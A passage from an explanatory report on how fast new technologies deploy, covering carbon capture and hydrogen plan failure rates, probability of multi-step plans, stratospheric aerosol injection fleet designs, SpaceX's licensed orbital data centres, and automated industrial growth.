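| Solar power | 3 GW | 2,000 GW | Over 2,000 GW in 2024 |
| Wind power | 40 GW | 2,000 GW | Over 1,100 GW in 2024 |
| Nuclear power | About 350 GW | About 1,050 GW | 377 GW in 2024 |
| Carbon capture | About 0.001 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year at Norway's Sleipner gas field | 3.7 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year | 0.04 billion tonnes in 2022 |

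Solar power had to grow 700-fold to meet its target, far more than wind or nuclear power, and it did so thirty years early. Nuclear power only had to triple, using designs that utilities had run for decades, but it has barely grown. All three were "existing technology" in 2004, so that label was almost useless for predicting which would spread.

The comparison overstates solar power's contribution in one respect, because Pacala and Socolow counted a wedge only if it displaced coal and came on top of what companies would have built anyway. Emissions did not stay flat. The energy sector released a record 37 billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2022, according to IEAGHG's *IEA Net Zero Roadmap Update* (2023). That is about 10 billion tonnes of carbon, more than Pacala and Socolow projected for a world without new climate policy. Hoffert was also right about the size of the task. Solar panels generated about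 2,100 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 0.24 TW, or roughly 7% of what he and his colleagues wanted from that 470 km square.

### What happens to plans

A forecast can also go wrong because companies often announce far more than they build. *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* (Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell, 2024) compares plans with outcomes for carbon capture, in which a plant separates CO₂ from its exhaust and pumps it underground. Between 1972 and 2018, companies failed to build 88% of planned capacity, and more than 90% in electricity generation. If companies had completed an earlier wave of projects, they would now capture about 0.27 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year instead of 0.04 billion.

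Kazlou and colleagues adjusted current plans for the failure rate. If companies finished every project, capacity would reach 0.34 billion tonnes a year in 2030, an increase of 0.30 billion. With 88% failure, only 12% of that increase would be built, bringing the total to about 0.07 billion. They also tried more optimistic assumptions.

| Assumption | Capacity in 2030 (billion tonnes of CO₂ a year) |
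|---|---|
| Current plans, 88% fail | 0.07 |
| Current plans, 76% fail, because more of them are in sectors with better records | 0.11 |
| Current plans, 45% fail, as for American nuclear plants planned in 1972–82 | 0.20 |
| Plans double by 2025, 45% fail | 0.37 |
| Median of the climate pathways that limit warming to 1.5 °C | 0.9 |

The comparison with nuclear power is generous to carbon capture, because nuclear plants already supplied 3% of American electricity when utilities made those plans. The industry was further along than carbon capture is now, and it still lost almost half of its planned capacity.

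Kazlou and colleagues then tested 641 published climate pathways against three limits on growth. Capacity in 2030 could not exceed 0.37 billion tonnes. In the 2030s it could grow no faster than nuclear, wind or solar power did at a similar stage, which allows between 0.95 and 4.3 billion tonnes by 2040. After that, yearly additions could not exceed those of nuclear power in its best years, relative to the size of the market. Only 10% of the pathways stayed within all three limits, and 76% of the 1.5 °C pathways exceeded the 2030 limit.

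The limits depend on a judgement about which technologies resemble carbon capture. If none of the plans fail, their number doubles, and carbon capture grows as fast as sulphur scrubbers did, about half of the pathways fall within the limits. Kazlou and colleagues consider this highly unrealistic, since scrubbers are cheaper and need no pipelines or underground storage. They also suspect that even their main comparison, with nuclear power, is too optimistic, because the oil crises of the 1970s gave nuclear power a push that carbon capture lacks.

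Carbon capture was already in use when these plans failed. Companies had operated it since the 1970s, and Sleipner has stored CO₂ under the North Sea since 1996. The 88% failure rate mostly reflects projects that nobody would pay for. A critic in 2005 who checked only whether the hardware existed would have badly overestimated carbon capture's prospects.

Green hydrogen has a similar record over a much shorter period. Producers make it by using renewable electricity to split water in a machine called an electrolyser. In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, Odenweller and Ueckerdt tracked 190 projects due to open in 2023. In 2021, companies had announced 4.3 GW of capacity for 2023, but only 0.3 GW, or 7%, opened on time. Almost none of that 0.3 GW came from the projects announced in 2021. Of the capacity announced in 2021, 86% was late and 14% no longer appeared in the records.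 No project that lacked a final investment decision in 2021 or 2022 opened on schedule.

The 7% and 88% figures are not directly comparable. Kazlou and colleagues' 88% is the share of planned capacity that companies never built, while Odenweller and Ueckerdt's 7% is the share of planned hydrogen capacity that opened in the promised year. Most of the missing hydrogen projects were delayed, and some will still open.

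The rate has since dropped to 4%. *Hydrogen project evaluation*, a page Ueckerdt wrote for the Austrian university IT:U, reports that companies delivered 0.5 GW of the 12.5 GW they had announced a year earlier. Installed capacity has still grown by more than 50% a year over the past five years, a more than sevenfold increase. The rate fell because the number of announcements grew even faster than the number of plants.

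Operating capacity was 0.92 GW in 2023 and would reach about 16 GW in 2030 if it grew 50% a year. Companies had announced 422 GW for 2030, and the median institutional and corporate scenario for limiting warming to 1.5 °C needs 350 GW by then. If the 50% growth continued, capacity would reach 350 GW in 2038, eight years late. The growth rate of working plants therefore gives a usable, if optimistic, date, whereas a forecaster relying on the announcements would have overestimated 2030 capacity by a factor of about 26.

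### The arithmetic of a chain

When several things must all go right, the chance of success is the product of their separate chances, provided they are independent. Suppose engineers have a prototype battery for cargo ships. For ships across the world to use it, a full-size version has to work, its cost has to fall far enough, companies have to build the factories, and ports in most countries have to install chargers. If each step has an 80% chance, then

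$$P = 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

A plan can be more likely to fail than succeed even if each of its steps is likely to succeed. The same is true of meeting a deadline. If a plan has four independent steps, and each has an 80% chance of being finished by 2040, there is a 41% chance that all four will be.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. With four steps at 80% each, the true figure can be anywhere from 20% to 80%. It is 80% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and 20% if no two of them ever fail at once. Real steps usually share causes, which moves the figure up. Suppose there is a 75% chance that governments tax shipping emissions. With the tax, each step has a 95% chance, and without it 35%, so that the average for each is still 80%. The chance that all four succeed is then

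$$0.75 \times 0.95^4 + 0.25 \times 0.35^4 \approx 0.61$$

Much of the risk in the four steps was the same risk, and multiplying 80% four times counted it four times.

Alternative routes also raise the chance of success. If a second technology, such as engines that burn ammonia, has its own independent chain of steps with a 41% chance, the chance that at least one technology works is $1 - 0.59^2$, or 65%. Having two independent ways to complete each step helps more, raising the chance to 96% for each step and 85% for the whole chain. However, this requires parts that fit together in any combination, which a ship's battery and an ammonia engine do not.

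| Case, with every step at 80% | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One route, independent steps | 41% |
| One route, steps that share a cause | 61% |
| Two independent routes | 65% |
| Two routes that share the same cause | 73% |
| Two independent ways to complete each step | 85% |

Shared causes make a single chain more likely to succeed, but they make a backup route less useful. The second route adds 24 percentage points to the chance of success when everything is independent, and only 12 when both routes need the same tax.

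The 190 hydrogen projects fell behind together because they shared so many risks. Odenweller and Ueckerdt suggest that supply disruptions from the pandemic, high electricity prices in Europe and rising interest rates may have hurt them all at the same time. The projects also had the same trouble finding buyers, and many were waiting for the same governments to write rules and pay subsidies. If the projects had been independent, a few bad ones would hardly have changed the total.

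The chain calculation is also easy to abuse, because cutting a forecast into more steps can make it look hopeless. Four steps at 80% each give 41%, while eight give 17%. But if the eight are the original four split in half, each half should have a chance of about 89%, and the result should stay at 41%. Each figure also has to be the chance of a step *given* that the earlier ones succeeded. A shipping battery that has already become cheap is much more likely to attract factories than one whose price is unknown.

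A plan is much more likely to succeed if it can do without some of its parts, as Pacala and Socolow's list of fifteen options shows. If each option had a 60% chance of delivering its wedge, a plan that required seven particular options would have about a 3% chance of success, while a plan that could use any seven would have about a 90% chance. The 90% figure is too high because the options are not independent. Pacala and Socolow acknowledge that wedges compete, since a power station can be replaced only once, and that most need some price on carbon. Still, the gap between the two figures explains why they were untroubled by the prospect that some options would fail, as two of the four in the table so far have.

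### Prototypes differ in how close they are

Technologies not yet on sale differ in how close they are to market, though critics sometimes treat them all as equally speculative. The IEA rates each technology's readiness from 1, a basic idea, to 11, a mature product. The agency was tracking more than 400 designs in 2022, and the IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026) reports 50 upgrades in 2025. If the list has not grown, about one in eight designs moved up that year. At that pace, a typical technology climbs one level about every eight years, which is fast enough for one that is a single level from the market but too slow for one that is five levels away. This estimate is crude because some designs climb quickly and others never advance again.

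The hardest stage is often building the first full-size plant. The IEA's 2022 note calls this stage the "valley of death", where a technology can stall despite a large potential market. A demonstration plant usually loses money, and in some industries it costs more than $1 billion. Makers of small, mass-produced equipment can try a full-size version for far less.

Whether a technology can be mass-produced or must be designed for each site probably matters more than whether it is new. Odenweller and Ueckerdt note that solar and wind power, which consist of many identical units, do not have the high failure rates of carbon capture. Electrolysers are a mixed case because factories can mass-produce the stack, the part that splits the water, but engineers have to design much of the surrounding plant for each site.

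In 2007 the IPCC distinguished between the short term, when a technology at the pilot stage can contribute nothing, and later, when it may contribute a great deal. If a prototype needs ten years to reach the market, a twenty-year forecast leaves it ten years to spread, and the formative phase alone has typically taken longer than that.

### Another technology may do the job

A plan can still work without a slow technology if something else can take its place. The IEA's 2021 pathway had plants capturing 1.7 billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2030, and the 2023 version cut this to 1.0 billion. According to *Minimal role for carbon capture, utilization, and storage* (Hauber, 2026), carbon capture provided less than 5% of the reductions to 2050 in the 2025 version, while renewables, electrification, fuel switching and efficiency provided over 82%. Hauber's employer, the Institute for Energy Economics and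 Financial Analysis, has long criticised carbon capture, but the direction of the IEA's revisions is not in dispute. The IEA also lowered the amount of electrolysis it thought necessary each year, partly because electric vehicles and electric heating were improving quickly.

The pathways that passed Kazlou and colleagues' tests relied on lower energy demand, different diets, or a later start to strong climate action. Of the pathways that keep warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot, only one passed, and it uses no carbon capture.

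A forecast that relies on unbuilt technology can still come true if another technology can achieve the same result. For example, the world could get most of its electricity without fossil fuels by 2045 through solar, wind or nuclear power. Forecasts that specify the technology, such as computing in orbit or companies capturing a billion tonnes of CO₂ from the air by 2045, have fewer ways to succeed. Even broad goals can lack substitutes. Once the world has passed 1.5 °C, getting back below it within the century requires removing CO₂, which clean electricity can't do by itself.

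Substitution also makes a pathway hard to prove wrong. An analyst who replaces each late technology with a faster one can publish a successful route to 2050 every year while the late technologies fall further behind. The IEA replies, as it does about its solar projections, that its scenarios are not predictions. *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) explicitly presents the net-zero scenario as a route to a chosen goal. That is a good answer to anyone who calls the 2021 pathway a failed prediction. The finding that almost half of the emissions cuts needed unfinished technology was a warning about how much work remained, and the IEA used it to argue for more research.

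That answer is weaker when someone cites the pathway as evidence that the goal is achievable. That claim needs separate evidence for each step, and the IEA found that technologies still at the prototype stage would, on average, have to reach the market faster than the fastest energy technologies of the past.

### Whether spending can shorten development

Governments can pay to speed up a technology, so a determined government may get one built faster than past technologies were. The IEA estimated in 2022 that governments would need to provide at least $90 billion by 2026 for demonstration projects, about half of the total cost. The estimate covers two or more competing solutions to each problem, plus some spare projects because a few will fail.

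The plan saves time by running demonstration projects in parallel. The IEA acknowledges that developers normally build them one after another so that each team learns from the last. Building them together gives up some of that learning. In the 1960s, American utilities similarly ordered reactors faster than anyone could learn from the first ones.

There is good evidence that the benefits of public research exceed its costs. The IEA's 2026 report describes reviews of several long-running American programmes whose benefits were at least three times their costs. European governments funded early designs for floating plants that liquefy natural gas. The IEA expects such plants to provide more than an eighth of the world's liquefaction capacity by 2030. Public money also supported the first research on lithium-ion batteries and nearly all the early work on new kinds of geothermal power.

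These examples are much weaker evidence that spending makes development *fast*. The gas plants date from the late 1990s, so they will have taken about thirty years to reach that share. Battery research began in the 1970s, and governments paid for geothermal work for some forty years before large private investments began. The IEA also chose these examples as successes. The Covid-19 vaccines, which governments paid for in advance, are a better precedent for speed, but they drew on thirty years of earlier research. Hoffert's comparison, the Apollo programme, took eight years from President Kennedy's speech to the first landing, but it produced only a handful of spacecraft for one customer and did not have to sell them to the rest of the world.

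Public funding also makes separate projects depend on a single decision. In 2021 the US Congress gave a new Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations about $21 billion, the largest of the national programmes the IEA listed as encouraging signs. In May 2025, under a new administration, the Department of Energy cancelled 24 of the office's awards on the same day. The awards were worth about $3.7 billion and funded projects designed to solve different problems, including carbon capture and cleaner cement.

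## How do engineers justify planet-wide systems that need new hardware?

Engineers usually justify such a system by dividing it into parts, showing that each part resembles something that already works, and calculating how many units the planet needs. The arithmetic is often sound, but the forecast date usually depends on one or two numbers that nobody has measured at full size, such as a satellite's weight per kilowatt or the time a new aircraft takes to develop. Two proposals show how much those numbers matter, one for a fleet of aircraft that would cool the Earth and one from SpaceX for up to a million satellites that would do the work of data centres.

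### Copying a volcano

In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines threw about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide (SO₂) into the stratosphere, the calm layer of air above the weather. Over several weeks the gas formed tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, which reflected some sunlight into space. The Earth was about half a degree Celsius cooler the following year. Stratospheric aerosol injection would copy this effect continuously.

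Droplets released near the ground wash out in days. In the tropics the stratosphere begins at about 17 km, and slow winds there carry droplets towards both poles for a year or so before the droplets sink. Most designs therefore release them at about 20 km, at fairly low latitudes.

*Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years of deployment* (2018) is the standard engineering case. Wake Smith, a former aviation executive, and Gernot Wagner, a climate economist, imagined a programme that starts in 2033 and offsets half the growth in human-caused heating from then on. They compared guns, rockets, balloons and aircraft, and chose aircraft.

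Smith and Wagner then found that no existing aircraft could do the job, even with extensive changes. Airliners fly no higher than about 13 km. Reconnaissance planes reach 20 km but carry only a tonne or two. At 20 km the air is less than a third as dense as at 12 km, so a wing at the same speed produces less than a third of the lift. They proposed a new tanker that would lift 25 tonnes and be roughly as heavy as a medium-sized airliner, with about twice the wing area and four engines instead of two.

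| | Year 1 | Year 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 8 | Just under 100 |
| Flights | About 4,000 | About 60,000 |
| Sulphur carried | 0.1 million tonnes | 1.5 million tonnes |
| SO₂ released | 0.2 million tonnes | 3 million tonnes |
| Approximate cooling | 0.03 °C | 0.4 °C |

Duffey and colleagues later estimated that 7.6 million tonnes of SO₂ a year at high altitude would cool the Earth by 1 °C. The cooling figures are based on that estimate, assuming that cooling is proportional to the amount of SO₂.

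Smith and Wagner (2018) estimate that stratospheric aerosol injection would cost about $3.5 billion before the first mission, including about $2 billion to develop the airframe. Running the programme would then cost an average of $2.25 billion a year, or roughly $1,400 per tonne of SO₂. Smith's *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020) gives about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling, compared with about $11 billion implied by the 2018 figures. Even the higher estimate is far less than the cost of replacing the world's energy system, which is why the proposal attracts so much attention.

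### The assumptions behind the fleet

The new aircraft is the most obvious assumption. Airbus took eight years to get the A350 from launch to airline service in 2015, and Boeing took seven and a half for the 787. Each cost well over $10 billion to develop, at least five times Smith and Wagner's figure for the airframe. Their tanker should be cheaper, since it carries no passengers, uses modified versions of existing engines and does not have to burn less fuel than a competitor. A small, determined programme can also move much faster than an airliner manufacturer. Lockheed flew the first U-2 spy plane within a year of getting approval in 1954, although it carried only one pilot and a camera, a much lighter load than a tanker's.

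No government has publicly ordered such a tanker. If a government ordered one in 2027 and development took as long as the A350's, the first missions would start in 2035, and the programme would reach 60,000 flights a year in 2049.

Smith and Wagner also make a less obvious assumption, that their aircraft can carry molten sulphur and burn it in flight. The oxygen comes from the surrounding air and weighs as much as the sulphur, so 25 tonnes of sulphur becomes 50 tonnes of SO₂. Nobody has flown a sulphur burner of this size. If it failed, the aircraft would have to carry the SO₂ itself, and the programme would need about 120,000 flights and nearly 200 aircraft in its fifteenth year. That would roughly double the programme's cost but might not delay its first flight.

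Droplet size could matter more than either. A tonne of sulphur reflects the most light when it forms droplets a few ten-thousandths of a millimetre across. An aircraft leaves a dense trail in which new droplets collide and merge into bigger ones, which reflect less light per tonne and fall sooner. Climate models mostly leave out this stage because they spread the gas evenly over boxes of air a hundred kilometres wide or more. Pinatubo is good evidence that sulphur cools the planet, but little evidence of what happens in narrow trails or when sulphur is added to air that already holds last year's droplets.

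### Using aircraft that already exist

Releasing the particles at a lower altitude would make the new tanker unnecessary only if existing aircraft could carry enough of them. Near the poles the stratosphere begins at about 8 to 10 km, which airliners reach every day. *A subpolar-focused stratospheric aerosol injection deployment scenario* (2022), by Smith and six co-authors, called for about 175,000 flights a year to 13 km to cool the polar regions by 2 °C, at about $11 billion a year. They judged that existing military tankers could not carry enough at that height, and again proposed a new design, in a fleet of about 125.

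Three years later Smith co-authored *Low-altitude high-latitude stratospheric aerosol injection is feasible with existing aircraft* (2025), led by Alistair Duffey of University College London. Duffey and colleagues simulated releasing SO₂ at an altitude of 13 km at 60° north and south, in each hemisphere's spring and summer, when there is sunlight to reflect. In their model, 12 million tonnes a year cooled the Earth by about 0.6 °C. They suggested using modified Boeing 777 freighters for the releases.

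Droplets released at the lower altitude fall out within months, so each degree of cooling takes about 21 million tonnes a year, nearly three times as much as at 20 km. The cooling is also concentrated at high latitudes, so the tropics, where most of the people most exposed to heat live, get less of it. A 777 freighter carries about 100 tonnes, so releasing 12 million tonnes a year would take 120,000 full flights. At three flights a day, that would occupy about 110 aircraft all year, moving between hemispheres with the seasons. Boeing has built only a few hundred of these freighters.

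Duffey and colleagues argue that modifying an existing aircraft would be much quicker than designing a new one. That is probably true, but conversions can be slow too. Australia ordered air-to-air refuelling tankers based on the Airbus A330 in 2004 and received the first in 2011. Boeing won the contract for the KC-46, a tanker based on its 767 airliner, in 2011 and delivered the first in 2019. Much of the trouble in both programmes was with the boom that passes fuel to another aircraft, which a sulphur plane would not need. Five years seems a reasonable guess for a sulphur freighter, so if it were ordered in 2027, the first flights would be in 2032, about three years sooner than with a purpose-built fleet.

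### The trouble with better particles

Sulphuric acid droplets warm the stratosphere and help to destroy ozone, so some researchers would rather use solid minerals such as calcium carbonate, alumina or diamond dust. In *Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies* (2025), Miranda Hack and colleagues at Columbia University asked whether anyone could supply and spread these materials. Wagner, a co-author of the 2018 fleet design, also worked on the paper.

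Diamond is ruled out because the world makes far too little of it. Demand for zirconia or titania would strain producers and raise prices. Calcium carbonate and alumina are plentiful, but they have to reach the air as separate grains less than a micrometre across, and powders that fine stick together. Clumps reflect less light for their weight than single grains and fall faster. Hack and colleagues found that breaking up clumps at the necessary rate would be hard with present equipment, and concluded that the range of possible outcomes is wider than in models of ideal particles.

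The objection is strongest against solid particles and barely applies to the sulphur plan, because a gas needs no grinding and the world already produces about 80 million tonnes of sulphur a year. But a common reply to worries about ozone is that engineers will have moved to a cleaner particle by the time it matters, and the objection weakens that reply.

| Stage | Aerosol cooling |
|---|---|
| In regular use | Sulphur supply, freight aircraft that reach 13 km, research aircraft that carry small loads to 20 km |
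| Tried at tiny scale | Balloon releases of SO₂, in amounts from a few grams to a few hundred grams |
| Only designed | The 25-tonne tanker for 20 km, the in-flight sulphur burner, sulphur tanks for a 777, bulk spraying of solid particles |

The decision to begin affects the date more than any of these engineering problems. An airframe that is harder to build than expected or a failed burner might delay deployment by a few years, but the wait for permission has no upper limit. Harvard researchers spent most of a decade on a balloon experiment called SCoPEx, which would have released a kilogram or two of material. They cancelled a 2021 test of the empty balloon in northern Sweden after the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected, and Harvard ended the project in 2024 without a flight. Smith and Wagner chose 2033 as the start of a scenario. Treating that date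 as a prediction means assuming that governments will agree, which is not part of their calculation.

### What SpaceX has permission to build

SpaceX has regulatory permission for its orbital data centres but lacks most of the hardware. In January 2026 it applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American agency that licenses radio frequencies, for a system of up to a million satellites, which it described as a first step towards a civilisation able to use all the Sun's power (FCC, 2026). The FCC approved the system, now called Starmind, on 25 November 2026.

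The FCC's licence for SpaceX's orbital data centers covers less than the headlines suggested. The satellites will normally communicate by laser through Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, and the FCC granted them radio frequencies as a backup for tracking and commands (GeekRadar, *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit*, 2026). Marcia Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives the deadlines.

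| Deadline (25 November) | Share of the million | Satellites working in their assigned orbits |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | – | 1 |
| 2035 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 2038 | 50% | 500,000 |
| 2040 | 100% | 1,000,000 |

SpaceX has to meet these deadlines to keep the licence, but nothing compels it to build the system. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* notes that the authorisation does not specify whether the company must launch all the satellites. SpaceX has more than 11,000 satellites in orbit after seven years of launching Starlink, and the 2035 deadline alone calls for about nine times as many.

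*Starmind* (Canales 2026), a briefing for satellite investors, reports that the FCC required no bond (money a company forfeits if it misses its deadlines), ordered no environmental review and declined to judge whether orbital data centres make commercial sense. The agency accepted SpaceX's plan for disposing of dead satellites only below 600 km. SpaceX's own layout puts nearly all the satellites in the four of its six altitude bands above that height, and the company must file a final debris plan before using them. Canales used to work for Viasat, a rival whose objection the FCC rejected in the same order, so his conclusion that Starmind will be a pilot fleet at most deserves some caution. His launch figures are easier to trust because they come from SpaceX's statements and public approvals.

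### SpaceX's case

SpaceX made its argument most fully in its June 2026 S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Eka (2026) summarises the main points in *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*. American electricity generation has been flat for fifteen years, and SpaceX treats it as a hard limit on how much AI the country can run. A solar panel in orbit produces more than five times as much energy per square metre as one on the ground.

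The fivefold figure for solar energy in orbit is about right. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, and a satellite that follows the line between day and night almost never enters the Earth's shadow, so it receives nearly 33 kilowatt-hours per square metre a day, compared with five or six at a sunny site on the ground. But ground panels are cheap, so the extra output alone saves little. The satellite gains more from needing no batteries for the night, no grid connection and no land, each of which can delay a project on Earth for years.

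SpaceX plans to start launching computing satellites as early as 2028, according to Fortune (2026). Its goal is to add 100 GW of orbital computing every year, which Eka reads as a target for the late 2020s. In an early version of its S-1, SpaceX warned investors that the technology is unproven and may never be commercially viable, and that delays to Starship would hold back its plans (Particle News, summarising a Reuters report).

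### Ten thousand launches a year

Eka also quotes a launch weight from the S-1 of about one million tonnes a year for 100 GW, or 10 kg per kilowatt of computing. The whole world now launches about 3,000 tonnes into orbit a year, so the goal is more than 300 times the current total.

Starship, SpaceX's new and much larger rocket, is supposed to close this gap. The investor Tunguz gives its design payload as 100 tonnes to low orbit with every part reusable. The number of launches is then

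$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ tonnes}}{100 \text{ tonnes per launch}} = 10{,}000 \text{ launches a year}$$

or 27 a day, one every 53 minutes. SpaceX itself says only that its goal "will require thousands of launches per year". That fits this calculation, and would still fit if a later Starship carried 200 tonnes.

By late November 2026 Starship had reached orbit twice. American authorities have approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year across three sites: 25 in Texas, 44 at Kennedy Space Center in Florida and 76 at neighbouring Cape Canaveral. If each flight carried 100 tonnes of Starmind satellites, SpaceX could add 1.45 GW a year and would need 69 years to launch the capacity it hopes to launch in one year. But Starship also has to carry new Starlink satellites and fuel for NASA's Moon landings. Canales (2026) argues in *Starship, Falcon 9, and the Satellite Launch Shortage*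 that launch capacity already sets the schedule of every large satellite network.

Launch pads are a bigger problem than fuel. Starship burns roughly 1,100 tonnes of methane per launch, so 10,000 launches would use about 1.5% of American natural gas production, and the satellites would generate the same amount of energy in about two months. But SpaceX would need 27 pads that each launched every day of the year, far more often than any pad ever has. Neighbours and air traffic authorities would also have to accept a launch and two landings a day at each pad.

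### Heat

People often assume that cooling is easy in space because space is cold. A vacuum carries no heat away, so a satellite can cool itself only by radiating. The heat that a flat panel gives off from both sides is

$$P = 2\,\varepsilon\,\sigma\,A\,T^4$$

where $A$ is the panel's area in square metres, $T$ its temperature in kelvin, $\sigma$ a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and $\varepsilon$ a measure of how well the surface radiates, about 0.9 for a good coating. At 60 °C, or 333 K, each square metre gives off about 1,250 watts. A satellite with 100 kW of computers turns nearly all of that power into heat, so it needs about 80 square metres of radiator, or perhaps 90 after allowing for warmth arriving from the Earth. Its solar panels would cover about 300 square metres. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives the satellites'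 size as 70 to 75 m, which would suit panels of that area.

Physics therefore allows a 100 kW satellite, but it is doubtful that one can weigh only a tonne, as SpaceX's ratio requires. The main radiators of the International Space Station weigh nearly 7 tonnes and remove 70 kW, or about 95 kg for each kilowatt. They were designed decades ago and run close to freezing point, which halves their output compared with panels at 60 °C. But per kilowatt, they weigh almost ten times as much as SpaceX allows for the entire satellite. One of Nvidia's standard racks of 72 AI chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws about 120 kW, which uses up the allowance before anyone adds a solar panel, though SpaceX can leave out the steel frame and much of the wiring. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* assumes about 16 tonnes for a thousand chips, which for Nvidia's H100 comes to around 23 kg per kilowatt,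 more than double SpaceX's figure.

### Chips that nobody can repair

Radiation looks like a less serious problem for computing in orbit than engineers once feared. In 2025 Google, which has its own orbital computing project, tested one of its AI chips with a proton beam. The chip's memory began to malfunction only at nearly three times the dose that a shielded satellite would receive in five years.

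Ordinary failures may matter more. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training job on about 16,000 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. Technicians can replace broken parts on the ground, but a satellite's owner has to launch spares in advance or accept that the satellite will slowly lose capacity.

Chips also become obsolete. If a satellite is worth running for five years, keeping a million in orbit means replacing 200,000 a year, or about 550 a day. The same number would have to burn up in the atmosphere or move to a disposal orbit. At one tonne each, the replacements alone would need 2,000 launches a year. With the 145 launches a year approved today and a five-year life, SpaceX's fleet would stop growing at 72,500 satellites and 7.25 GW.

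SpaceX also plans to design its own chips. SpaceWar reports that the investors' case holds only if several things all go right, including that the D3 chip, from a planned SpaceX factory called Terafab, closes a gap of five to six generations in manufacturing technology. Particle News reports that SpaceX has no long-term contracts for chip supply.

### Cost against the ground

Canales reviewed four independent cost models, which put orbital computing at roughly 1.5 to more than 3 times the price of the same capacity on the ground. Launch prices explain much of the spread. Space Insider estimates that launching on Falcon 9, SpaceX's current rocket, costs about $74,000 per chip, roughly twice the price of the chip. At SpaceX's target price for Starship, $100 per kilogram, the launch cost would fall to $1,600 per chip.

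A rough calculation shows how little an orbital data centre must cost to compete with one on the ground. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that SpaceX built its newest data centres on the ground for $2.7 million per megawatt, which must exclude the chips. Electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $2.6 million over five years, for a total of $5.3 million. At 10 kg per kilowatt, a megawatt in orbit weighs 10 tonnes, so SpaceX can spend about $530 per kilogram to build and launch the satellite, excluding the chips. If launching on Starship costs $100 per kilogram, that leaves $430 per kilogram for the spacecraft, which is very little for hardware that has to work in space. If the satellite weighs 23 kg per kilowatt, the total budget falls to $230 per kilogram.

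Orbit compares better for other companies, because Morningstar puts the usual industry cost of a ground data centre at about four times SpaceX's, which raises the budget to about $1,300 per kilogram. But a satellite lasts only as long as its first chips, while a building on the ground outlasts several generations of them. Starcloud, a start-up in the same business, has based its own case on a launch price of $30 per kilogram. That case could easily fail at $500, the price that, according to Canales, its chief executive cited in March 2026.

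| Stage | Starmind |
|---|---|
| In regular use | Falcon 9, laser links between Starlink satellites, AI data centres on the ground |
| Done once or twice | Starship in orbit; an Nvidia H100 running AI models on a 60 kg Starcloud satellite launched in November 2025 |
| Only designed | The 70-metre satellite, rapid reuse of Starship's upper stage, the D3 chip, disposal above 600 km |

### When could it reach 100 gigawatts a year?

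Falcon 9 and its larger version, Falcon Heavy, provide the best available growth rate. SpaceX launched them about 25 times in 2020 and about 165 times in 2025, an increase of 46% a year. Suppose Starship reaches its approved 145 launches in 2030, then grows as fast as Falcon did, with regulators approving every increase. The 2030 figure is generous, since Falcon took about fourteen years to reach that level. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

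| Assumption | Year SpaceX launches 100 GW |
|---|---|
| 145 launches in 2030, then 46% growth a year; 100 tonnes each; 10 kg per kilowatt | 2041 |
| Starship carries 200 tonnes | 2039 |
| Satellites weigh 30 kg per kilowatt | 2044 |
| Starship reaches 145 launches in 2035 | 2046 |
| Launches grow by 20% a year | 2053 |

The assumed growth rate in launches affects the date most, shifting it by twelve years, and it has the weakest evidence. Falcon sustained 46% growth for five years, and Starship would have to sustain it for eleven. Tripling the satellites' weight adds only three years to this schedule, although by the cost calculation it might make them not worth launching. Even in the first row, the goal is reached more than a decade after the late 2020s.

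The FCC's deadlines are easier to meet than SpaceX's own goal. With 46% growth, Starship could lift about 270,000 tonnes by the end of 2035, enough for 100,000 satellites of up to 2.7 tonnes each, if it carried nothing else. By the end of 2038 the total would be about 910,000 tonnes, enough for half a million satellites of up to 1.8 tonnes each. With 20% growth, Starship would have lifted only about 300,000 tonnes by the end of 2038, and SpaceX would miss that deadline even with one-tonne satellites.

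## Could AI and robots make deployment faster than it has ever been?

Robots that could do most physical work would probably make deployment faster than it has ever been, because they could build factories, power stations and more robots without being held back by a shortage of workers. Several researchers have estimated how fast a fully automated industry could grow, and they typically find that it could double about once a year, whereas physical output now takes decades to double. Their estimates start from the day capable robots exist, and in late 2026 robots still fail at many jobs that most adults find easy.

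### Why past speeds might stop being a guide

A company that wants to double its output today usually needs more workers as well as more machines. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) points out that a country would gain little by building many more factories, because it would have nobody to staff them. Americans therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots did the work, a country could reinvest far more of its output, partly by building more robots to staff new factories.

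The argument that AI and robots could speed up deployment is a serious reply to the outside view. Jewell and Cherp ask anyone who expects unusually fast growth to explain why the forces that shaped past growth will now combine to produce a different result. People made and installed every technology in the historical record, so a workforce of manufactured robots would be new.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the change into three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers, for instance by watching through phone cameras and giving each worker advice. Then robots replace the workers and run factories that make more robots. Molecule-scale machines come much later, and could copy themselves faster because they are small.

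The first stage needs no new hardware. Davidson and Hadshar guess that it would raise physical output about tenfold, as more productive workers double output, better-run companies triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs double it again.

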